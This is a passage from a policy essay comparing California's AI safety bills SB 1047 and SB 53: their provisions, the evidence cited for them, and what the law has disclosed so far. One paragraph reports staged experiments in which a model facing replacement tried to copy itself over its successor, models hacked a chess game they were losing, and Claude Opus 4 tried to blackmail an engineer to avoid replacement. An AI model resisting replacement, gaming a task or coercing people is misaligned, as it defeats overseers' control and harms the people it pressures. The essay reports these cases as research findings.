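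"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" argues that a government that wants evidence-based policy should first pass rules that produce evidence. It lists 15 goals for such rules, including risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. SB 1047 contained versions of all three, so by this standard Newsom's demand for evidence was partly a reason to sign the bill.

Rishi Bommasani, one of the California report's two lead writers, had earlier written *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) with Li and other academics. It also called for more transparency and better ways of detecting risks early, so the two papers agree on a good deal. But it put more weight on using scientific understanding to guide policy, and proposed a blueprint that would pair possible future conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses.

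A blueprint like that might have improved SB 1047. For example, the bill could have required testing and incident reports immediately, and outside audits only once a developer rated one of its models "high" for biological risk. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent that rating in July 2025, so the audits would have started about ten months after the veto. But developers do most of the testing, so a company that wanted to avoid audits could test less thoroughly for dangerous capabilities. Lawmakers would also have to agree on the triggers in advance, which might be nearly as hard as agreeing on the law.

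A more basic objection to early regulation is that it creates risks of its own. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that a strong precautionary principle therefore gives no useful guidance, because a rule against taking risks would forbid regulation too. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban whatever nobody has proved safe. It has less force against Casper and his co-authors, since a duty to report incidents can be cheap and easy to repeal. They still need to show that each of their 15 rules would reveal something worth its cost, and a long list of reporting duties can become expensive.

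The Chamber of Progress made that complaint about SB 53 in a letter reprinted in the Senate's floor analysis. It said the bill would divert companies' time to "hypothetical risks" and that published reports could help malicious actors find a model's weaknesses. The second point has some merit, and the bill lets developers redact material for security. The Chamber also attacked a $100 million threshold for computing costs that the final bill did not contain. Supporters were out of date as well. In a letter in the same document, the sponsors praised a provision letting the Attorney General redefine who was covered, which Wiener had already removed.

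### What SB 53 kept and dropped

SB 53 kept SB 1047's compute threshold, written safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protections and proposed public computing cluster. It dropped the duty to take reasonable care and most of the state's power to stop a company from doing something dangerous. The right-hand column follows the September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

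| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if an unreasonable risk remained | Allowed, but a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment |
| Content of the safety plan | Had to meet a standard of reasonable care | The developer decides |
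| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees generally | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Customer checks at computing clusters | Required | None |

According to CalMatters, Wiener told the September hearing that the bill was "very light touch" and warned that doing nothing could lead to much harsher rules after a disaster. That warning is a better answer to Irwin's question than the one he gave in 2024, because it gives even people who care only about innovation a reason to want a modest law early. But it is a prediction about politics, and he offered no example.

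Some late changes reduced the evidence SB 53 would produce. The July version would have required developers to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights. The final text requires a report only if the access results in death or injury, so thieves could copy a model and the state might not find out until somebody was hurt. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because they are some of the most useful evidence about rare disasters.

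The definition of catastrophic risk also narrowed. The July text covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the final text covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack that a criminal used a model to plan but carried out personally would fall outside that part of the definition, however much damage it did. SB 1047 would have covered some attacks of this kind on critical infrastructure.

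By dropping audits, SB 53 also departed from the expert report, which had treated outside checking as essential. The law does penalise a large developer that breaks its published plan or makes false statements about it. But because the developer writes the plan and faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation, it has a reason to keep its promises vague.

### The evidence behind SB 53

In 2024, committee staff relied mostly on open letters and endorsements. A year later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection could cite experiments, companies' safety reports and the International AI Safety Report. Its analysis opened with that report's "evidence dilemma": acting early on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, while waiting may leave society unprepared.

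Some of the evidence was available before SB 1047's first hearing, including the toxic-molecule study, GPT-4's attempt to hire a TaskRabbit worker and the extinction statement. A classroom exercise at MIT had also been published by then. Students without scientific training used chatbots for an hour and got the names of four possible pandemic pathogens, along with advice on obtaining them. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it did not measure marginal risk. Staff could have cited it in 2024, noting this limitation.

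The newer experiments mostly concerned loss of control. In one, a model facing replacement tried to copy itself over its successor. In another, models that were losing at chess hacked the game. In a third, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and the model tried to blackmail the engineer. Researchers staged all three situations, and the engineer was fictional. The results show that models can behave this way under pressure, which few people could have demonstrated in early 2024. They don't show how often models would do so in ordinary use.

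Staff were more careful in places by September. In July they had written that Claude "blackmailed the engineer", and they changed this to say that it had indicated an intent to do so. Other errors remained. Both analyses describe the 10^26 threshold in at least one place as operations per second, although it is a total. In a statement included in the July analysis and repeated in the Senate's September floor analysis, Wiener said the expert report emphasised "growing evidence" of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The report's phrase was "unclear but growing evidence", which the sponsors quoted in full.

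Even so, the evidence was much stronger in 2025. A legislator could look up what a company had tested and found, instead of relying on the signatures of famous people. But the 2025 bill was much weaker than SB 1047, which needed strong evidence more because it could have stopped a company from releasing a model.

### What SB 53 has disclosed so far

As of early December 2026, the state was not yet required to publish anything about incidents. From January 1, 2027, its emergency services office must send the Legislature an anonymised summary every year, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. The first summaries could be very short because the law covers only a handful of developers and defines an incident narrowly. Short summaries would be weak evidence of safety, since the law doesn't require reports of most near misses.

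Large developers must also send the office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. By December the office should have received several rounds. These summaries could be the most valuable documents the law requires, because a company's most capable model is often one it has not released. But they are confidential and exempt from California's public records law, so researchers and voters cannot learn from them directly.

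The public has mainly gained the companies' own safety plans and reports on new models. Several companies already published such documents, and the law lets them use an existing safety report to comply, so it is hard to tell how much of this is new. The main difference is that a company can now be penalized for breaking its promises.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said it had complied, because it read the framework as requiring the disputed safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Outsiders could make the accusation because the framework was public, but they could not settle it, since OpenAI had written the framework and no auditor was required to check compliance.
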